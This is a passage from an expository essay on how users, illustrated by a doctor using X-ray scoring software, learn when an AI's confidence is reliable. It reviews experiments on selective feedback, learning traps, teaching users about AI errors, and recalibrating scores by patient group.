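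A doctor can learn something from how often she and the software agree. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and she is right about 95% of adults and 70% of children. If her errors are unrelated to the software's, the two will agree on 89% of adults with a score of 90%, but on only 54% of children with that score. She could notice this difference without learning any outcomes, but she couldn't tell whether she or the software was responsible for it. If she knows that she is weaker with children, she may well blame herself. If the same features mislead both her and the software, they may agree on most children and make the same mistakes.

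Jones and colleagues' data show that people's own knowledge can help them judge an assistant's arguments, but only to a limited extent. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the assistant had a track record, people discussed a question whose answer they felt sure about. If the assistant disagreed, it changed their minds 84% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 57% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, so they could partly tell good arguments from bad ones. Jones and colleagues found no such difference on the questions people felt least sure about.

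### Simple rules that block further learning

Selective feedback sometimes slows learning only a little. In *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012), people learned from several cues when to make a positive decision, such as hiring an applicant. Some got feedback on every trial, and others only after a positive decision. Full feedback produced the best performance, but the difference was small after 300 trials. A third group received partial feedback. When only 20% of cases were positive, this group learned more slowly and seemed to still be improving after 500 trials. This result is more relevant to a doctor, because confident errors are also rare.

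The gap was larger in *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, where people chose the better option 76% of the time when they saw only the result of their own choice, and 88% when they also saw what the other option would have given them.

*Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025) used a task that required people to discover that one cue changes the meaning of another, which neither of the previous tasks did. Participants played beekeepers who decided whether to approach or avoid cartoon bees, which differed in their legs, wings and body pattern. Bees with a particular combination of two features, such as two legs and a dotted body, were dangerous, and all the others were safe. Participants lost three points for approaching a dangerous bee and earned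 one point for approaching a safe one. Avoiding a bee left their score unchanged. Half the participants always found out whether the bee was dangerous, while the others found out only if they approached it.

The researchers then tested which rule each person was using, after 96 trials of learning. These are the results for people who saw the bees in random order:

| Feedback | Used both features | Used only one feature | No clear rule |
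|---|---|---|---|
| After every decision | 72% | 5.3% | 22.7% |
| Only after approaching | 48% | 21.3% | 30.7% |

Someone who decides that all dotted bees are dangerous will avoid them all, so she will never approach a safe dotted bee with six legs, the only experience that could correct her. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, introduced this task and called the result a learning trap, a false belief that remains stable despite extensive experience. In their version, which had four features, fewer than a quarter of people learned the full rule when feedback depended on approaching.

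People were more likely to fall into the trap of using a single feature when they met dangerous bees early. Liu and colleagues arranged the first 24 trials for one group so that people met dangerous bees before they had seen both kinds of safe bee with one dangerous feature. When they got feedback only after approaching a bee, 42.7% of this group ended up using a single feature, twice as many as with a random order. With full feedback, only 8% did. Another group saw every kind of safe bee before the first dangerous one, but 28.9% still used a single feature, which was no better than with a random order.

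Bad luck with a single option can cause the same problem. As Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) explain in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Denrell and March described a "hot stove effect" in 2001, in which people avoid an option after a bad result and so do not find out that it is usually good. In 2005 Denrell applied this idea to prejudice, arguing that a person with a low opinion of a group avoids the people who might change her mind. Suppose an AI is right about 80% of the patients in some group, and doctors stop consulting it for that group if it gets two or more of the first five wrong. About a quarter of the doctors would stop, and they would get no further evidence that they had been unlucky.

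These traps lead people to rely on something too little, whereas a doctor who never checks confident answers relies on them too much. The same doctor could make both mistakes. If the software failed only for children on portable machines, one bad case could make her distrust it for all children, and she might never learn that it was reliable for those on the fixed machine. Unlike the beekeepers, she can still compare the software's answer with the outcome later, because the answer stays on the screen even when she ignores it. She can't do this if she stops looking at the answer, or if ignoring it means that nobody orders the scan that would show whether it was right.

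### What works in her favour

The calculation may make the doctor's task look harder than it is, because it gives every case the same weight. Missing a collapsed lung in a child is hard to forget. Jones and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people learn a lot from being confidently wrong. If the doctor and the software were both certain about a child and both wrong, she might watch its scores for children from then on.

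Li, Gureckis and Hayes found that frequent losses can help people avoid the learning trap. They gave 215 people the bee task in two versions, one where most bees earned a point and one where most cost a point. Among people who got feedback only after approaching a bee, the odds of using the full two-feature rule at the end were about eight times as high in the version with frequent losses. Li, Gureckis and Hayes attribute this to the extra attention that losses attract. But the versions also differed in the feedback people got when they used a one-feature rule. With frequent gains, someone using such a rule avoided the bees that would have revealed her mistake. With frequent losses, she kept approaching them, and half the bees she approached cost her a point. So frequent losses may have helped because people experienced their rule's errors. A doctor can't learn from her confident errors in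 this way if she never hears about them.

Remembering the errors also gives her only half of the table. If she remembers all 13 confident errors and none of the right answers, she knows that eight involved adults and five involved children. To see that five is a lot, she has to know how few of her patients are children. Many doctors would know that, and for a familiar characteristic such as age, that knowledge may be enough.

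A familiar label also helps because she can start with a suspicion. Suppose she thinks the software is equally likely to be wrong about 40% of children or about 10%, perhaps because she has heard that its developer trained it on adults. Each confident error on a child is four times as likely at the 40% rate as at the 10% rate, and each right answer is two-thirds as likely. By Bayes' rule, if the rate really is 40%, she will need about 10 children with known outcomes, on average, to become 95% sure of it. If she starts with odds of 1 to 20 for the 40% rate, she will need about 19.

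Users seem to be more suspicious of language models on some kinds of content than on others. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of participants reported that they always verify factual content and 51.6% that they always verify numbers, compared with 36.6% for creative ideas. To explain why they had come to trust or doubt a chatbot, they most often mentioned mathematical mistakes and invented references. These are self-reports, and they are hard to reconcile with the low rates of checking in other surveys. But they suggest that people look for errors in categories that already have a name and a bad reputation. Similarly, a doctor may suspect early on that an AI is less reliable for children, but never consider that it might be less reliable for patients whose X-rays show a fold of skin.

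Once she has a suspicion, she can search the records instead of waiting for new cases. She could look up the outcomes of 13 children with a score of 90% in an afternoon, whereas she would have to wait for 260 cases to get the same sample. Few users may think to do this while they are trying to get each case right. In the recruitment experiments in *Living and Learning*, people whose task was to perform well kept their incorrect beliefs, while those whose task was to learn hired more applicants, saw a more representative sample and corrected their beliefs.

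Some professionals see enough cases to reach even the larger numbers in the first table. A radiologist who reads 50 chest X-rays a day with the software would see 870 in less than four working weeks and 8,000 in 160 working days. But if she learned the outcome for only one case in a hundred, even the easiest problem in the table would take 26,000 X-rays, which is more than two years of work. An emergency doctor who read ten X-rays per shift, with the same rate of follow-up, would need 2,600 shifts.

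## What changes when people are given help

A hospital could tally the software's record by age group and tell its doctors that when the software shows 90% for a child, it is right only 60% of the time. The doctors would no longer need to collect enough cases, hear the outcomes or think to separate the cases by age. They would still have to apply this information to the right patients and use it to make better decisions, and experiments on different kinds of help suggest that people don't always do either.

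### Feedback about the task instead of single outcomes

In 1965 Todd and Hammond had 72 students look at drawings on cards and estimate a number printed on the back from three cues: the size of a circle, the position of a line across it and the position of a pointer on its edge. One group learned the right number after each card. A second group received feedback that let them compare how well each cue predicted the number with how much they were relying on it, and a third received both kinds of feedback. According to Holzworth, the feedback about cues helped more than the right answers did, and adding the answers didn't help further. In a 1965 study by Newton, people predicted school grades from four cues, and feedback improved their accuracy when it included how well each cue predicted the grades.

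Castellan found no such benefit with 972 students and cues that had only two values. All the students saw the outcome of each of 300 trials. Every 10 or 20 trials, most also saw a five-second message. It showed how well each cue predicted the outcome (its validity), how closely their own answers followed each cue (its utilization), both of these, or their percentage of right answers. None of these messages improved performance overall, and the ones about validities and utilizations tended to make it worse. In a task where both cues were informative, students who saw only outcomes were right on 71% of the last 100 trials, compared with 67% to 70% for those who also saw validities. A student who always followed the better cue would have been right on about 80%.

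Castellan suspects that the messages covering only the last 10 or 20 trials did harm because their figures varied so much. A hospital dashboard could have the same problem, because if software is right 90% of the time, its accuracy over the last 20 cases will usually fall between 80% and 100%.

The form of the feedback matters too. Castellan cites a 1971 report by Hammond in which graphs and verbal descriptions helped people learn a curved relation between cue and criterion, but correlations did not. A list with one validity per cue would be just as unhelpful for learning an interaction. In the main example, the list would make case type look worthless, when the user needs to know how valid the AI's confidence is for each type.

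### Practising one cue at a time

A trainer can also help people without explaining anything, by changing the order in which they practise. *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task* (Mi and Summerfield, 2026) used a version of the weather task with six shapes. One group of 50 people practised with one shape at a time, and another group of 59 practised with three different shapes at once. Both groups then practised briefly with three shapes and took a test without feedback, in which every trial showed three shapes. The people who had started with single shapes did better, although they had less experience with trials like those in the test. In a second experiment, people who started with single shapes also did better on combinations that neither group had practised.

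Mi and Summerfield explain this by how people assign credit. Suppose a square and a circle point to sun, a diamond points strongly to rain, and the day turns out sunny. A person can adjust her opinion of each shape as if it had appeared alone, which reduces the diamond's weight too much. Or she can compare the outcome with her prediction from all three shapes together, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The second method takes more effort but leads to the correct weights. In the fitted model, people used it more often if they had first practised with single shapes.

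The shapes' weights added up in this task, and Mi and Summerfield think the benefit may be smaller when cues interact. There would be no benefit in the main example, because neither confidence nor case type reveals the interaction on its own. A user might even do worse, because Edgell found that people made less use of an interaction if it became relevant only after they had begun the task.

Dividing the practice by case type would make more sense. A doctor could review 50 old X-rays of adults and then 50 of children, seeing the software's score and the outcome each time, so that she would have only one cue to learn in each set. Brehmer's students distinguished two tasks more sharply when they learned them one at a time. But Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about an AI carry over even between obviously different tasks, so she might trust the software too much when she starts on the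 children's X-rays. Whoever arranged the X-rays would also need to know already that age mattered.

### Teaching people where an AI fails

A trainer who knows where an AI fails can also teach people this directly. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, did so with carefully chosen examples. Their simulated AI answered questions about Wikipedia passages. It was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty online workers each answered nine teaching questions. After each one, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and some typical words from the topic, then wrote down in their own words what they had learned. For each of 15 new questions, they then chose whether to answer it themselves or leave it to the AI, without seeing the AI's answer.

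Only 25 of the 50 people wrote accurate lessons, even though the AI's errors were perfectly regular. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when it was good at musicians, and the other 11 wrote something irrelevant. People with accurate lessons scored 62.8 out of 100 for how well their answers matched the right ones, compared with 53.5 for the rest. Some of that difference may be because careful workers both write better lessons and give better answers. The taught group as a whole scored 58.2, about the same as an untaught group that could see the AI's answers (57.6).

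*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a later study, tested ready-made lessons. A program searched for groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. In one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. Those who had taken the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who had not. People who took a simpler course, which left out the descriptions and used groups found by another method, were right 80.4% of the time. The difference between the two courses could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear how much the descriptions helped.

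The lessons made no difference when people answered exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5, an older language model. Accuracy was 74.4% with lessons and 75.0% without. People who had no lessons but saw advice, beside the questions, on whether to use the AI did worst, at 69.8%. This difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Everyone in the traffic-light study, taught or not, received a card showing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of photograph. The AI was 86% accurate on photographs without traffic lights and 62% accurate on those with one to four. But someone trying to find out whether a photograph contains a traffic light cannot know which figure applies. Information about a group of cases is useful only if the user can tell which cases belong to it before knowing the answer.

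### Predicting failures without answering better

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had not helped with exam questions. They first checked whether the AI's errors formed patterns worth teaching, using two measures for any group of cases:

coverage = the AI's errors in the group / all its errors

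error ratio = the AI's wrong answers in the group / its right answers in the group

In the earlier X-ray example, the software showed 90% confidence for 100 children and 900 adults, and was wrong about 40 of the children and 60 of the adults. Children have a coverage of 40%, because they account for 40 of the 100 errors, and an error ratio of 40/60, or .67. A warning about all patients would have a coverage of 100% but an error ratio of only 100/900, or .11, so it would mostly apply to cases the software gets right.

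Stringham and colleagues considered a group of problems worth teaching people about if the AI's error ratio was at least .5, meaning that it got at least one in three wrong. In a set of school mathematics problems, five types met this standard for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the newer GPT-4o, only one type met it, accounting for 11.2% of the errors. Both models therefore had teachable patterns of error, but better models may have fewer.

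Neither measure takes confidence into account. In the main example, the AI is right half the time for both types, so A and B each have a coverage of 50% and an error ratio of 1. A difference appears only if someone calculates the error ratio for high-confidence answers alone, where it is .11 for type A and 1 for type B.

The exam study measured how often people gave the right answer with the AI's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that a person may correctly suspect the AI is wrong and still not know the answer. In the exam study, people working alone were right 52.8% of the time and the AI was right 72.9% of the time. At an error ratio of .5, the AI is still right two-thirds of the time. If people found such questions as hard as the others, following advice not to use the AI would lower their accuracy on those questions by about 14 percentage points. A doctor who distrusts both the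 software and her own judgment has more options, such as ordering a scan or asking a radiologist.

Stringham and colleagues tested whether people could predict the AI's failures. Twenty participants, all doctoral students in language technology or their friends, looked at 20 exam questions and said whether they would use the AI for each. They then studied descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen participants improved. The average improvement was .88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is a large effect. But no comparison group judged the questions twice without studying the descriptions, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

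The lessons also made predictions worse for four subjects. These are the largest improvement among the named subjects, the result for elementary mathematics, and all four declines:

| Subject | Correct predictions before the lessons | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
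| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions named nearly all the subjects that improved. In the subjects that got worse, people seem to have applied descriptions to questions they did not clearly fit. A doctor who has learned that scores are too high for children would rarely make this mistake, because the record gives the patient's age. She could much more easily misapply a warning about "images with faint edges".

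### Three ways to pass on the same fact

A hospital that knows the software's record for children has at least three ways of using it. Suppose the software gives a child's X-ray a score of 90%:

| Remedy | What the doctor sees | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the rule beforehand | "90%" | Remember the rule, recognise that it applies and adjust the score |
| Show reliability for this type of case | "90%", and a note that such scores are right for 60% of children | Give the note more weight than the score |
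| Correct the score | "60%" | Take the score at face value |

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested the effect of telling people how often an AI is right on particular types of case. The 225 participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. The researchers described the AI as 90% accurate, but each participant also saw two groups of five items on which it was right only 40% or 20% of the time. For these items, some participants saw a note about how often the AI was right on that type.

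People given the AI and notes did better than people without any AI in the review and bird tasks, but not in the satellite task, where people were already about 90% accurate by themselves. Overall accuracy was not significantly higher with the AI and notes than with the AI alone in any of the tasks. The notes helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answer often accepted its mistakes with these birds, while those who also saw the note did better.

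The notes made no significant difference on the fake reviews they applied to. There were only two possible answers, so participants told that the AI was right 20% of the time could have been right 80% of the time by always choosing the opposite answer, even if they knew nothing about hotel reviews. Many may not have realized this, or may not have wanted to go against the AI on every such review. With about 25 people in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

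A more recent experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), tested showing people a probability for each case instead of the AI's record on that type of case. People solved 24.6% of the problems in a reasoning test alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with various kinds of AI support. Adding a probability to the AI's answer did not raise accuracy significantly. People who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 16.2% for those who saw written explanations, but the differences between conditions were not quite statistically significant (p = .055).

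### Correcting the score within groups

If the developer corrects the scores for each case type, the user no longer has to learn how the meaning of a score depends on case type. In the main example, the AI would show 90% or 10% for type A answers and 50% for every type B answer. She could then judge each answer by its score alone, although she still could not tell which type B answers were wrong.

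Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested a correction of this kind with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and stated their confidence. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated overall. For one group, the researchers biased the choice of the 21 cards. When the pile had more red cards than the AI's confidence implied, these participants tended to see too many black cards, and when it had fewer, they tended to see too many red ones. At the same AI confidence, participants' own impressions therefore tended to mislead them.

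The researchers then used data from 302 people to recalibrate the AI's score for each level of a participant's own confidence, rather than for each type of case, and showed the corrected scores to a new group. Participants made the best guess about 2 percentage points more often than with the original scores. The evidence was strong when their first guess had been the best one and weak when it had not. After a poor first guess, people who saw an unbiased sample of cards did at least 15 points better than the group with biased samples and uncorrected scores. The correction removed only part of the mismatch between the AI's confidence and the participants' own, which may be why it helped so little.

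There is also a theoretical reason to expect such corrections to make learning easier. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses regret, the total payoff a learner loses compared with someone who knew the best decisions from the start. Suppose the user has H levels of confidence in her own judgment, the AI has B possible scores, and she makes T decisions. Without further assumptions, her worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √(H · B · T), because she has to learn separately what to do for each combination of her confidence level and the AI's score.

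If the predicted outcome never becomes less likely as her confidence or the AI's rises, she needs only one cutoff on the AI's score for each level of her own confidence. A suitable learning method can then keep regret to the order of √(H · T · log T), however many scores the AI uses. With four confidence levels and ten AI scores, she would learn four cutoffs instead of 40 separate decisions. By the same reasoning, a doctor might need eight cutoffs if scores meant different things for adults and children, but only four if the scores were corrected and her own confidence was equally reliable for both groups. These results describe an ideal learner who sees every outcome, whatever she decides, so they don't predict how quickly a doctor would learn.

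Well-calibrated confidence scores may not be the best ones for teaching an AI's users. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested 300 novices, who estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous, practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then judged new images without it. The AI's original confidence scores understated its accuracy. Among people who saw these scores, calibration error fell from .063 to .041 (0 is perfect). People who saw recalibrated scores, or only the AI's verdicts, did not become better calibrated. Accuracy improved by about 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups.

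That doesn't justify leaving a child's score at 90%, because the experiment measured people's judgments after the AI was gone, whereas the doctor has the software in front of her. Correcting an overconfident score also makes it more cautious, and more caution helped the novices. Correcting scores would conflict with improving people's own judgments where the correction made scores more extreme.

Correcting the scores could mislead a doctor who had already learned to discount them. Suppose she had learned that, when the patient was a child, the odds of a right answer were a sixth of what the score implied, so she read 90% as 60%. If the hospital corrected the score to 60% without telling her and she applied the same discount again, she would give the software only a 20% chance of being right.

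### Finding the group in the first place

Someone has to identify the unreliable group before any of these remedies can help. Stringham and colleagues tested whether programs could identify groups of errors that the researchers already knew about. They scored the programs' descriptions of these groups from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The simplest method, which gave a language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and set of questions. The method used for the lessons in the exam study never averaged above 3.25. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important, so anyone who learned from them could apply them to the wrong cases.

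Correcting the scores has an advantage here, because the software only needs to recognise the group, not describe it. If nobody could say what the X-rays had in common in a region of overconfidence like those Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found, a doctor could not learn a rule about it, but a developer could still correct the scores. Even multicalibration, however, protects only the groups in the chosen collection.

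The hospital can also pool its doctors' cases. Twenty doctors who learned 30% of outcomes would see the 870 X-rays from the earlier calculation between them in fewer than five shifts each, instead of the 87 one doctor would need.

Correcting the score takes much more data than noticing that it is wrong. Thirteen children are enough to show a problem, but if the software is right about 60% of children, an estimate from 13 could easily be off by 25 percentage points. The hospital would need outcomes for about 370 children with that score to estimate the software's accuracy to within 5 points with 95% confidence. If the hospital learned 30% of outcomes, this would take nearly 25,000 X-rays, or more than 120 shifts for each of the 20 doctors. A developer with records from many hospitals could collect the outcomes sooner, but they would help only if the software failed on the same kinds of patient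 in each hospital.
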